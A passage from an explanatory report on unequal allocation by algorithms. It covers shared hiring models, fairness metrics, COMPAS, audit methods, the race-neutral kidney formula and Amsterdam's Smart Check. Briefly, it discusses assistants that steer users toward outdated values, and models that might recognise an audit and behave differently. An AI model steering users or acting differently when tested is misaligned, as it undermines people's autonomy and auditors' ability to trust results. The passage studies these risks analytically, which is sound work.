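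However, eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, 20.1 per cent of the older group were excluded, compared with 14.5 per cent of the younger group. Most models favoured Black and female candidates. Wang and colleagues found much the same but did not test age. Age is also at issue in a lawsuit against Workday, whose hiring software many employers share.

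Each candidate faced the same single rival in all ten models' tests, so someone paired with a stronger rival would rightly lose every time. In a real job search the competition changes from one vacancy to the next, so the figure of 17.3 per cent does not mean that one worker in six would be unemployable.

### Who gains and who loses

Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm hired one person, so the same number of people found work however firms chose. When firms shared a model, successful applicants got jobs they liked more, because the same people received many offers and could pick. Applying widely also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model. This helps people who lack the time to apply everywhere, but not those whom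 the shared model ranks last.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers can also lose, because a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring overall once everyone uses it. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. Each firm's interviewer independently ranks the good candidate first 60 per cent of the time, and an algorithm does so 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its list. The good candidate is hired 88 per cent of the time when both firms use their own interviewers, but only 85 per cent when both use the algorithm, because both firms miss the good candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person last.

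If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which happens 85 per cent of the time. If both use their own interviewers, the chance that one of them hires the good candidate is 88 per cent, because the second interviewer can notice the candidate if the first one doesn't. Yet each firm improves its own chances by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both switch and end up slightly worse off.

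The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in a related model of hiring, monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The more serious complaint is about distribution, because an applicant rejected by one independent judge gets a fresh chance with the next, and a shared model takes that chance away. However, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk that someone will be rejected everywhere.

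### How assistants might hold norms in place

Norms about who deserves what do change, but a system that learned them at one moment may keep applying the old ones. The St George's program reproduced the judgments of a 1970s admissions panel and was still using them in late 1986.

AI assistants might also slow change in people's own values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) presents a mathematical model of this effect. In the model, everyone has a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point in an abstract space, and the values that would serve them best are another point, which moves as conditions change. People follow that second point by learning from experience, but their neighbours and their assistant also pull on them. The assistant pulls them towards an estimate of their values based on their past.

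If conditions change at a steady speed s, and neighbours are left out, a person trails behind by

lag = (s / w) × (1 + a / u)

where w is how fast people learn from experience, a is how strongly the assistant influences them, and u is how fast it updates its picture of them. With the model's standard settings, a and u are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. An assistant with five times the influence makes the lag six times as long as it would be with no assistant. If that assistant also updates five times as fast, the lag falls back to double. What holds values in place is therefore a persuasive assistant with an outdated picture of its user.

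People in the model don't notice the problem. They use the assistant more when it agrees with them, but a person and the assistant can agree perfectly while both are out of date.

The effect grows if institutions follow public opinion. If they respond to it as fast as people learn from experience, conditions change at half their natural speed even without assistants, at a third with the standard assistant, and at a seventh with the more influential one. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

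In the model, very strong social pressure moves everyone to the population's average values, which takes a minority further than the majority from the values that suit them best. Suppose the best values are at +1 on a scale for 90 per cent of people and at −1 for the other 10 per cent. The average is 0.8, so the majority moves by 0.2 and the minority by 1.8. Social pressure alone produces this effect, so assistants that learn from their users aren't the cause. But Tomašev and colleagues found that assistants that all carry the same developer-written values exert a similar pull towards the centre.

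As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its influence when its user's values lag behind the ones that would serve them best. In the simulations, this worked best when the assistant also learned faster. Otherwise, it relied on an outdated picture of the user and pulled them back once it regained its influence. However, a real assistant cannot measure how far someone's values are from the ones that would serve them best. Tomašev and colleagues accept that it would need a substitute measure, and a poor one could lead the assistant to steer people instead of freeing them.

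The model contains no data on real users, and it is built on the assumption that changing with the times is good. Its designers acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights. If a society were turning against a minority, assistants that held people to their earlier views might protect that minority.

### Would people do any better?

These patterns also occur without computers. Officers returned to familiar districts before they had software, and lenders have never learned what became of the people they refused. Employers share prejudices, as British medical schools did without Franglen's program.

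Human prejudice varies between firms, however. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) cite a finding by Kline's team that 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who meets a biased manager at one firm may meet a fairer one at the next, but loses that second chance if both firms use the same biased model. A shared model can also make bias easier to correct, since a vendor can fix it for every client, whereas managers have to change their minds one by one.

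To show that machines are worse, researchers would need to have people and algorithms judge the same real applicants for the same jobs, then compare how many applicants each rejects for every job, after adjusting for ability. The closest evidence comes from Toups and Bommasani, who found racial disparities across a set of models but not across human judgments of the same cases. However, they studied classification errors rather than hiring decisions.

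Employers could test whether the applicants whom every model rejects are capable by hiring some of them and comparing their performance with that of other recruits. If they did as well, the models would be excluding capable people. Records from before and after employers adopted a common system could show whether the same people now stay unemployed for longer. To test whether algorithms preserve old norms longer than people do, researchers could compare how long an algorithm and a human panel take to change their decisions after a law or policy changes.

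## How unequal allocation is detected

An auditor who suspects unequal allocation usually starts by checking whether the system selects some groups more often, makes more errors about some groups, or produces scores that mean different things for different groups. These tests often give conflicting results for the same system, and each can miss a real disparity.

### What an auditor can compare

Suppose a system flags people, either for something good, such as extra care, or for something bad, such as an investigation. A true case is someone who really has what the system is looking for, such as a serious illness or a false claim. An auditor can calculate four figures for each group:

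| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged people ÷ everyone in the group |
| False alarm rate | flagged people who are not true cases ÷ everyone who is not a true case |
| Miss rate | true cases without a flag ÷ all true cases |
| Flag accuracy | flagged true cases ÷ all flagged people |

A system has equal selection rates if the first figure is the same in every group, and equal error rates if the false alarm rate and the miss rate both are. Calibration concerns the score behind the flag. A score is calibrated across two groups if, for every value s,

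P(true case | score = s, group A) = P(true case | score = s, group B)

where the vertical bar means "given". Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, separates this from predictive parity, which requires only equal flag accuracy. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity if one group's flagged members mostly score far above the cut-off and another's only just clear it.

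Different people have reason to care about different measures. An honest claimant wants a low false alarm rate, and a sick patient wants a low miss rate. An official who reads the score needs calibration, because otherwise a score of 7 means different things for different groups.

### Why the measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 2,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are true cases. In both groups, the system misses 30 per cent of true cases, and 80 per cent of its flags are correct.

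| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 400 |
| True cases flagged (70%) | 700 | 280 |
| All flags, if 80% are correct | 875 | 350 |
| False alarms | 175 | 70 |
| People who are not true cases | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False alarm rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Someone in group A who has done nothing wrong is four times as likely to get a flag as someone like them in group B. Chouldechova's identity puts the table in one line. If p is the share of true cases, a the flag accuracy and m the miss rate, then

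false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a × (1 − m)

The last two factors are the same for both groups here, but p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. A designer could lower group A's false alarm rate to 4.4 per cent and keep 80 per cent of its flags correct, but the system would then miss 82.5 per cent of group A's true cases. The designer could instead give both groups group B's error rates, but flags would then be right 94 per cent of the time in group A and 80 per cent in group B, which would give officials a reason to take group A's flags more seriously.

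Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They asked for calibration, and also for true cases to have the same average score in both groups, and for everyone else to have the same average score in both groups. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals p. Call the average x among true cases and y among the rest. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

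p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

If x and y are the same across the groups, p must be the same too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0. The right-hand side is then undefined, so p can differ between the groups.

Equal selection rates are even harder to combine with the others. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that when p differs between groups, a system can have equal selection rates and equal error rates only if it is no more likely to flag true cases than anyone else, which makes it useless. A system can have both equal selection rates and equal flag accuracy, but in the example it would have to catch 2.5 times as large a share of true cases in group B as in group A.

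### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that Northpointe sold to American courts to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the county's scores from 2013 and 2014. The figures below come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counted any score above 4 as a flag and any new arrest within two years as reoffending.

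| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False alarm rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Flag accuracy | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk score was biased because, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as high risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, answered that in the same data its flags were about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that when rearrest rates differ, as they did here (51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants), equally accurate flags cannot give both groups the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate. Lowering the false alarm rate for Black defendants to match that of white defendants, with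 the same flag accuracy, would have raised the share of rearrested Black defendants the score missed from 28 to about 70 per cent.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's reporters made an error in building their two-year sample, which inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error distorts flag accuracy but hardly changes the false alarm and miss rates, so the main finding still holds.

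Northpointe's defence was also only roughly right. Among people with low scores, police rearrested 35 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants, so a low score meant slightly different things for the two groups. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) likewise found a racial gap in the time to rearrest within the low-risk group, but detected none in the medium- and high-risk groups. Taken at face value, the low-score figures suggest that COMPAS slightly underestimated Black defendants' risk of rearrest.

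But rearrest records miss offences that don't lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. As with benefit fraud, checking one group more than another can create a gap in the records even when both groups offend equally often. Nobody knows how much of the Broward gap arose this way.

### What the theorem leaves open

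The theorem takes the recorded rates as given, so it can't show that they are accurate. It also doesn't show that COMPAS struck the right balance between its errors, or that errors had to be so common. When police rearrested one of two defendants and not the other, COMPAS gave the rearrested defendant the higher risk score only about 64 per cent of the time. A more accurate score would have wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups.

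The result from Kleinberg and colleagues also gives no reason to prefer human judges. They point out that it holds however someone arrives at the scores, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict.

Near-equality between groups is often possible. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that few practitioners need measures to match exactly, and they found many models that came close on several measures at once when the groups' rates differed moderately. The identity shows how allowing a small difference in flag accuracy can narrow the gap in false alarm rates. With true-case rates of 50 and 40 per cent, flag accuracy of 80 per cent and a miss rate of 30 per cent, the false alarm rates are 17.5 and 11.7 per cent. If flag accuracy is instead 82 per cent in the group with the higher true-case rate and 78 per cent in the other, they become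 15.4 and 13.2 per cent. With true-case rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the same difference in accuracy still leaves a gap of more than ten percentage points. These results are arithmetically possible, but a designer still has to find a model that achieves them.

Unequal error rates do not prove a double standard either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that applying a single cut-off to everyone generally produces them. Suppose each person's risk is either 60 or 20 per cent, and the system flags everyone above 50. If half of one group and a fifth of another are at 60 per cent, the false alarm rates are 33 and 11 per cent, although the system treats two people with the same risk identically.

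### The four-fifths rule

Error rates and calibration require knowing who the true cases were. Employers never see the work of people they reject, so hiring audits mostly compare selection rates. The American standard dates from federal guidelines of 1978 and uses the ratio

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If an employer selects 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to justify scrutiny, provided chance is an unlikely explanation. Bommasani and colleagues test for chance with

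z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and q the selection rate for both groups together. They require z to be at least 1.96. Equal treatment would produce a difference that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20.

The ratio of selection rates is a poor measure of unequal treatment when a system selects nearly everyone. If it accepts 96 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.94, close to parity, but members of the second group are 2.5 times as likely to be rejected.

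### Averages that hide disparities

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. A tool recommends 70 per cent of the Black warehouse applicants and 30 per cent of the Black finance applicants, but 50 per cent of the white applicants for each job. Overall it recommends half of each group, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1.0 when the jobs are pooled, although it is 0.6 for finance alone.

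Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains what Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with games. Across all positions, its models recommended 58.3 per cent of white, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic, 53.3 per cent of Asian and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, and an earlier pooled analysis by the company's own researchers had also found nothing to prompt scrutiny. Analysing each position separately, however, revealed adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of jobs and against Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. If the models for those jobs had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

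In the study, 26 per cent of Black people's applications went to affected jobs, and 31 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one. Several accounts, including those by Stanford HAI and by Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, misreport the 26 per cent as the share of Black applicants affected.

When hundreds of jobs are tested, some will fail by chance. The 10.6 per cent figure is corrected for this, and would otherwise be 17.6 per cent. The cause of the disparities is still unknown, according to Stanford (2026), and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built.

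Combining racial groups can hide adverse impact, just as combining jobs can. In management, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in five of the 34 positions they could test, and against Asian applicants in none of 36. An auditor who compared white applicants with everyone else would have combined the two results.

Some disparities appear only when two characteristics are considered together. Suppose an employer receives equal numbers of applications from Black women, Black men, white women and white men. It selects 60 per cent of the white women and Black men, but 40 per cent of the white men and Black women. The selection rate is 50 per cent for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants, yet the ratio of Black women's selection rate to the highest group's is 0.67. Language models may show a similar pattern. Lukk cites a 2025 study by Jiafu An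 and colleagues in which models favoured women but penalised Black men.

Tools such as *FairVis* (2019) help auditors search for affected subgroups, but the subgroups shrink quickly with each added attribute. Four racial groups, two genders, three age bands and disability status make 48 combinations. A thousand applicants would average about 21 per combination, with far fewer in the rarest.

### Samples too small to show a real gap

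Suppose an employer really does select 50 per cent of the majority and 35 per cent of a minority group that makes up a tenth of applicants. The ratio is 0.7, well below the limit. To have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, an auditor needs about this many minority applicants:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.35 × 0.65 + (0.50 × 0.50)/9] / (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 89

The 1.96 is the threshold for statistical significance, the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, and the 9 is the number of majority applicants per minority applicant. The audit would need about 890 applicants in all. With 30 minority and 270 majority applicants, it would detect the gap only about one time in three. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more data. If the minority's rate were 45 per cent instead of 35, the auditor would need about 860 minority applicants.

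A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of fairness when the employer or the group is small. Pooling several jobs gives a larger sample, but opposite disparities can then cancel out. One way to avoid this is to test each job that has enough data, then add up the shortfalls without subtracting any surpluses, as Bommasani and colleagues did to get their figure of 40,800.

### When nobody recorded the group

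All these comparisons require knowing each person's group. About 60 per cent of applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they understated the problem, because they could not count affected applicants who had not given their race and had to leave out jobs where fewer than 30 people had given theirs.

Missing answers can also bias the measured selection rates. Suppose a system selects 50 per cent of the Black applicants who state their race and 30 per cent of those who don't, perhaps because people who expect discrimination are warier of the question. If half of the Black applicants answer, the audit will measure a rate of 50 per cent when the true rate is 40 per cent. In other cases the measured rate could be too low, and an auditor can't tell the direction of the error from the answers alone.

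Auditors sometimes guess group membership from names or addresses, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have selection rates of 60 and 40 per cent, a ratio of 0.67. If auditors misclassify a quarter of each group, and their errors are unrelated to who was selected, the measured rates will be 55 and 45 per cent. The ratio rises to 0.82, which is enough to pass the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But when selectors respond to names, as they seem to have done with British medical applicants in 1990, the name may be a better label than the applicant's actual group.

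### Correspondence tests

A correspondence test submits matched cases, so it needs no records about real people. The auditor randomly assigns each case a signal of group membership. Because the groups are otherwise the same on average, a consistent difference in treatment must come from the signal.

Suppose an auditor sends each of 1,000 employers a matched pair of applications, one from a white applicant and one from a Black applicant. In 900 pairs, both applicants get a reply or neither does, so those pairs don't show which applicant has an advantage. In 62 pairs only the white applicant gets a reply, and in 38 only the Black applicant does. If employers treated the applicants equally, those 100 pairs would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur only about one time in 50.

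A thorough audit both changes a signal, such as a name, and compares selection rates, because each method can miss bias that the other detects. Changing a signal detects only reactions to it, so it misses bias that is already in the rest of the file. An auditor who changed only a patient's race would have found nothing wrong with the health-care cost algorithm, because race was not an input. A record of how someone played pymetrics' games has no name to change. Selection rates can miss reactions to a signal. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced hiring data seemed to reach parity on the usual measures, although audit-study data still showed an absolute disparity of about 10 per cent.

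With language models, the form of the question can reverse the result, as Lukk's comparison of ratings and rankings showed. It is safest to test the form that the institution will use. If a model will score people one at a time against a cut-off, the auditor should ask for ratings. If a recruiter will paste in ten applications and ask for the best three, the auditor should ask for rankings and vary the order of the files. A slight preference may not show up in ratings on a five-point scale, but it can still make an applicant lose a place when the model ranks them.

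Disguised comparisons are the better test when a model might recognise an audit. The auditor can rotate names across different stories, as Lukk did, so that each story appears once with each group:

| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| Prompt 2 | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
| Prompt 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
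| Prompt 4 | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |

Differences between the stories cancel out over the four prompts, but the results are noisier than with identical cases, so the auditor needs more prompts. To see how large a gap chance alone produces, the auditor can run the same design with names from a single group. Identical cases are still worth trying first because they take little effort to set up. Unequal treatment of identical cases is strong evidence of bias, though equal treatment is only weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

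### Auditing the objective

The health-care cost algorithm would have passed an ordinary calibration check, because its fault was the choice of cost as the target. To find such a fault, an auditor needs a second measure of what the institution cares about, such as illness, and must compare that measure between groups with the same algorithm score.

Sometimes no good second measure exists. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) accepts that COMPAS may have to rely on rearrest because there are no data on reoffending, but describes using rearrest as a human choice whose biases people need to recognise. Researchers can still check whether a score behaves as its label implies. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this and applies it to COMPAS.

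Ragnedda and Ruiu want every consequential audit to establish who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why a given proxy stands for the social goal. It should also identify who controls the data and the model, who gains from the system, who bears its errors and who can contest a decision. A benefits system may look efficient because claimants do the work of gathering documents and appealing. Ragnedda and Ruiu would count that work when measuring the system's performance. They warn of "bias laundering", in which an audit makes a political choice about what to predict look authoritative to the public.

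These questions have no pass mark, so an institution could answer them all and still keep a bad target. An auditor can turn some of them into measurements, for example by following a sample of real appeals to see how long they take and how often they reach someone who can change the result.

Whoever controls the system also determines what others can find out about it. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven models and found that the company's training constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could see the results for millions of real applications and found adverse impact in dozens of jobs. Their agreement gave the company no power to edit or veto their work.

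### Finding neglected preferences

Comparing identity groups will not reveal that a minority preference was overlooked if the preference is equally common in every group. Suppose the town that funded ten sports facilities has 50 men and 50 women, and in each group 30 people want sports and 20 want music. Men and women each get an average of six projects they wanted, so the ratio between the groups is 1.0, even though the 40 people who wanted music got nothing they wanted.

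To find overlooked minorities, an auditor has to record what each person wanted and what they received. The simplest measure is the share of people who got nothing they wanted. A stricter check groups people by what they want and compares each group's share of the population with the share of the budget that went to its choices. In the town, none of the budget went to the choices of 40 per cent of residents.

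When decisions repeat, the auditor should also compare the number of people who lose every time with the number expected by chance, as Bommasani and colleagues did for rejected job applicants.

An auditor can give a language model the same open-ended request 1,000 times, count the different answers, and ask a sample of users which ones they prefer or would accept. If 55 per cent of users prefer one answer and 45 per cent prefer another, but the second appears only twice in 1,000 responses, the model is giving the majority's answer almost every time. This matters less when a question has one correct answer, so the auditor first has to separate differences in values from mistakes of fact.

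None of these figures seems to have an agreed threshold comparable to the four-fifths rule. The figures also depend on people saying what they want. Residents who never expected a music room may not have proposed one, so an auditor should ask some people about options not on the list.

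## What has been tried to correct unequal allocation

An institution that finds unequal allocation can change what the system predicts, the data it learns from, how training weighs different errors, the cut-off score, or how people make the final decision. Two attempts are unusually well documented. American transplant centres corrected a kidney formula and compensated many patients for the delays it had caused. Amsterdam spent years repairing a welfare-fraud model and then abandoned it.

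### Correcting the measure of need

When a model predicts the wrong thing, the most direct remedy is to change its prediction target. In the test on the hospital algorithm, switching the target from cost to a mixture of health and cost cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84 per cent. The remedy fails if the new target has the same flaw as the old one. For example, a count of diagnosed illnesses may also understate the needs of people who seldom see a doctor.

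In American kidney care, a formula understated Black patients' need. Doctors judge kidney disease by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. This is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and a few facts about the patient. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces how race became one of those facts. The first widely used formula, from 1999, raised the estimate for Black patients on the theory that they had more muscle on average, and so more creatinine. It eventually multiplied their result by 1.21, and a successor multiplied it by about 1.16.

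The multiplier mattered because American patients gain priority for a donated kidney the longer they wait, and their waiting time starts when they begin dialysis or their estimated kidney function falls to 20. Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and blood test result, and the formula without race puts both at 18. The white patient's waiting time has already started, but the Black patient's estimate is 18 × 1.21, or about 22, so theirs won't start until the unadjusted result falls to 16.5. If both lose two points a year, the Black patient's waiting time starts 21 months later than the white patient's.

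Some specialists thought that dropping race from estimates of kidney function would be an unscientific concession to campaigners. Earlier studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black people, so the adjustment for race had some statistical basis. Others replied that a yes-or-no category for race was poor science. Even an adjustment that is right on average overstates kidney function for every Black patient whose creatinine is not unusually high, and this error gave those patients a later place in the transplant queue. In 2021 a joint task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant rules, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022.

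### Giving back lost waiting time

The ban did not help patients who had already joined the list late. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* records a second policy, in force from 5 January 2023, that gave transplant centres a year to find Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. To qualify, a candidate needed an old test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment but 20 or below without it. The candidate's waiting time was then counted from the date of that test. One patient told Good Morning America that her start date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

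A national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues measured the policy's effects up to June 2025. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, 21,119 candidates gained a total of 51,061 years of waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with a margin of error from 3.5 to 7.0. Rates then fell slowly, at the same pace for Black candidates and everyone else, so the decline probably had a common cause.

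Kidneys are scarce, so these transplants could have been taken from other patients. The study covered 56,344 Black candidates and 124,970 others. If every extra transplant had been taken from the other candidates, they would have lost roughly 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. The study found no significant change for them, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.7 per 1,000. Another event in early 2023 could have contributed to the rise, but only if it affected Black candidates almost exclusively. Official monitoring by OPTN also found that the share of Black candidates who received a transplant before needing dialysis rose from 11.7 to 13.9 per cent.

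Many patients received no waiting-time credit. At Northwestern Medicine, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients flagged on the national list as possible beneficiaries. Only 109 gained waiting time. For another 104, the centre could find no suitable test result, while 26 had left the list, 26 had already received a transplant and nine had died. Nationally, 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings received a credit in the first year, according to Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*. The rate varied between centres.

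Jesse Schold, who led the research that Glasgow describes, suspects that patients with better access to care were more likely to have the old results. If he is right, the correction missed some of the people whom the health system had served worst. The Northwestern data do not confirm this, since patients who gained time and those who did not had similar insurance, education and neighbourhoods. But 274 patients were only enough to detect a large difference. The credit also could not help anyone who had never joined the list.

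### Reweighting the records

When past decisions were biased, designers can keep the target and change how much each record counts. Suppose a city has 200 old investigations, half of them of people with Western nationalities. Investigators found errors in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the others. A common method chooses weights that make the two groups look alike:

| | Western | Non-Western |
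|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 40 cases, each counted 1.25 times | 60 cases, each counted 0.83 times |
| No errors found | 60 cases, each counted 0.83 times | 40 cases, each counted 1.25 times |

Each group now counts as 50 cases with errors and 50 without, so the model gains little by treating nationality, or clues to it, as a sign of risk. This reweighting requires no new data. If investigators had been harsher on one group, it removes the average effect of that harshness but doesn't correct individual wrong labels. If the groups really did differ, it makes the model less accurate, and the records alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

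### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried this method on a model called Smart Check. The city began designing it in 2019, aware of the national childcare benefits scandal. Caseworkers were sending suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to do the first screening so that fewer people would be investigated and more of the investigations would be justified. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

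The design followed most of the available advice. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One staff member checked each flagged application, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

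The city also consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It had three objections, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The council considered it discriminatory to treat facts such as year of birth as signs of risk. It called the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables, which dealt with part of the first objection. Better data could not have resolved the other two objections. The council stopped taking part, and the city continued the project.

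In May 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version:

| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those whose applications were in order | 25.9% | 43.9% |
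| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants in the last row and harsher on foreigners in the other three. The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure understates the disparity for honest foreign applicants. It shows foreigners as 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, but among people whose applications were in order, the ratio was 1.7. People with non-Western nationalities did worst, and were wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of people with Western nationalities on the city's measure.

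Reweighting by Western and non-Western nationality brought the two groups almost level, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, as one would expect from Chouldechova's identity. The disparity also widened for full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Nobody at the city had checked the results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model with equal results for migrants overall could still treat migrant women unfairly.

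The city nevertheless thought it had succeeded. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, it wrote that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model.

The biases had now reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was about as good as caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to the cut-off. More than half of the training cases had merited an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Suppose a model flags 70 per cent of the applications that merit an investigation and 30 per cent of the rest. If half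 of all applications merit one, 70 per cent of its flags are right, but if only 7 per cent do, that share falls to 15 per cent and the model flags a third of all applicants. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but the cut-off would not explain why the biases had reversed.

The city's own, milder account is that false positives fell, the model appeared to outperform the old method, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of bias may be compatible, because the pilot was small. If it covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the women and 9 per cent of the men, a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in five even if the model treated women and men equally. The accounts of how well the model performed are harder to reconcile.

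Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

### Searching for a less unequal model

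Another remedy changes what training tries to achieve. Designers can give a minority's errors more weight, or minimise

prediction error + k × gap between groups

where a larger k puts more emphasis on equality. Somebody has to choose k, and the formula gives no guidance. In the earlier example of clinic visits, counting the minority's errors 19 times would produce the halfway estimate of 15 points per visit, which only moves error from the minority to the majority.

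Sometimes, however, designers can reduce a gap with little loss of accuracy. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still select different people, because training involves chance, such as which records the model learns from. A firm can train many models and use the least unequal one that is accurate enough. Hays, Laufer and colleagues did this with public data on income, employment and mortgages in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025). The difference in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 per cent between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent.

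They also worked out when a firm can reasonably stop training new models. It should train another as long as the expected reduction in the gap is worth more than the cost of training. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a per cent. Computing time cost about $0.00004 per model. Real lenders use far more than the 3,000 records in each of these tests, which makes training more expensive and probably leaves less variation between models to exploit.

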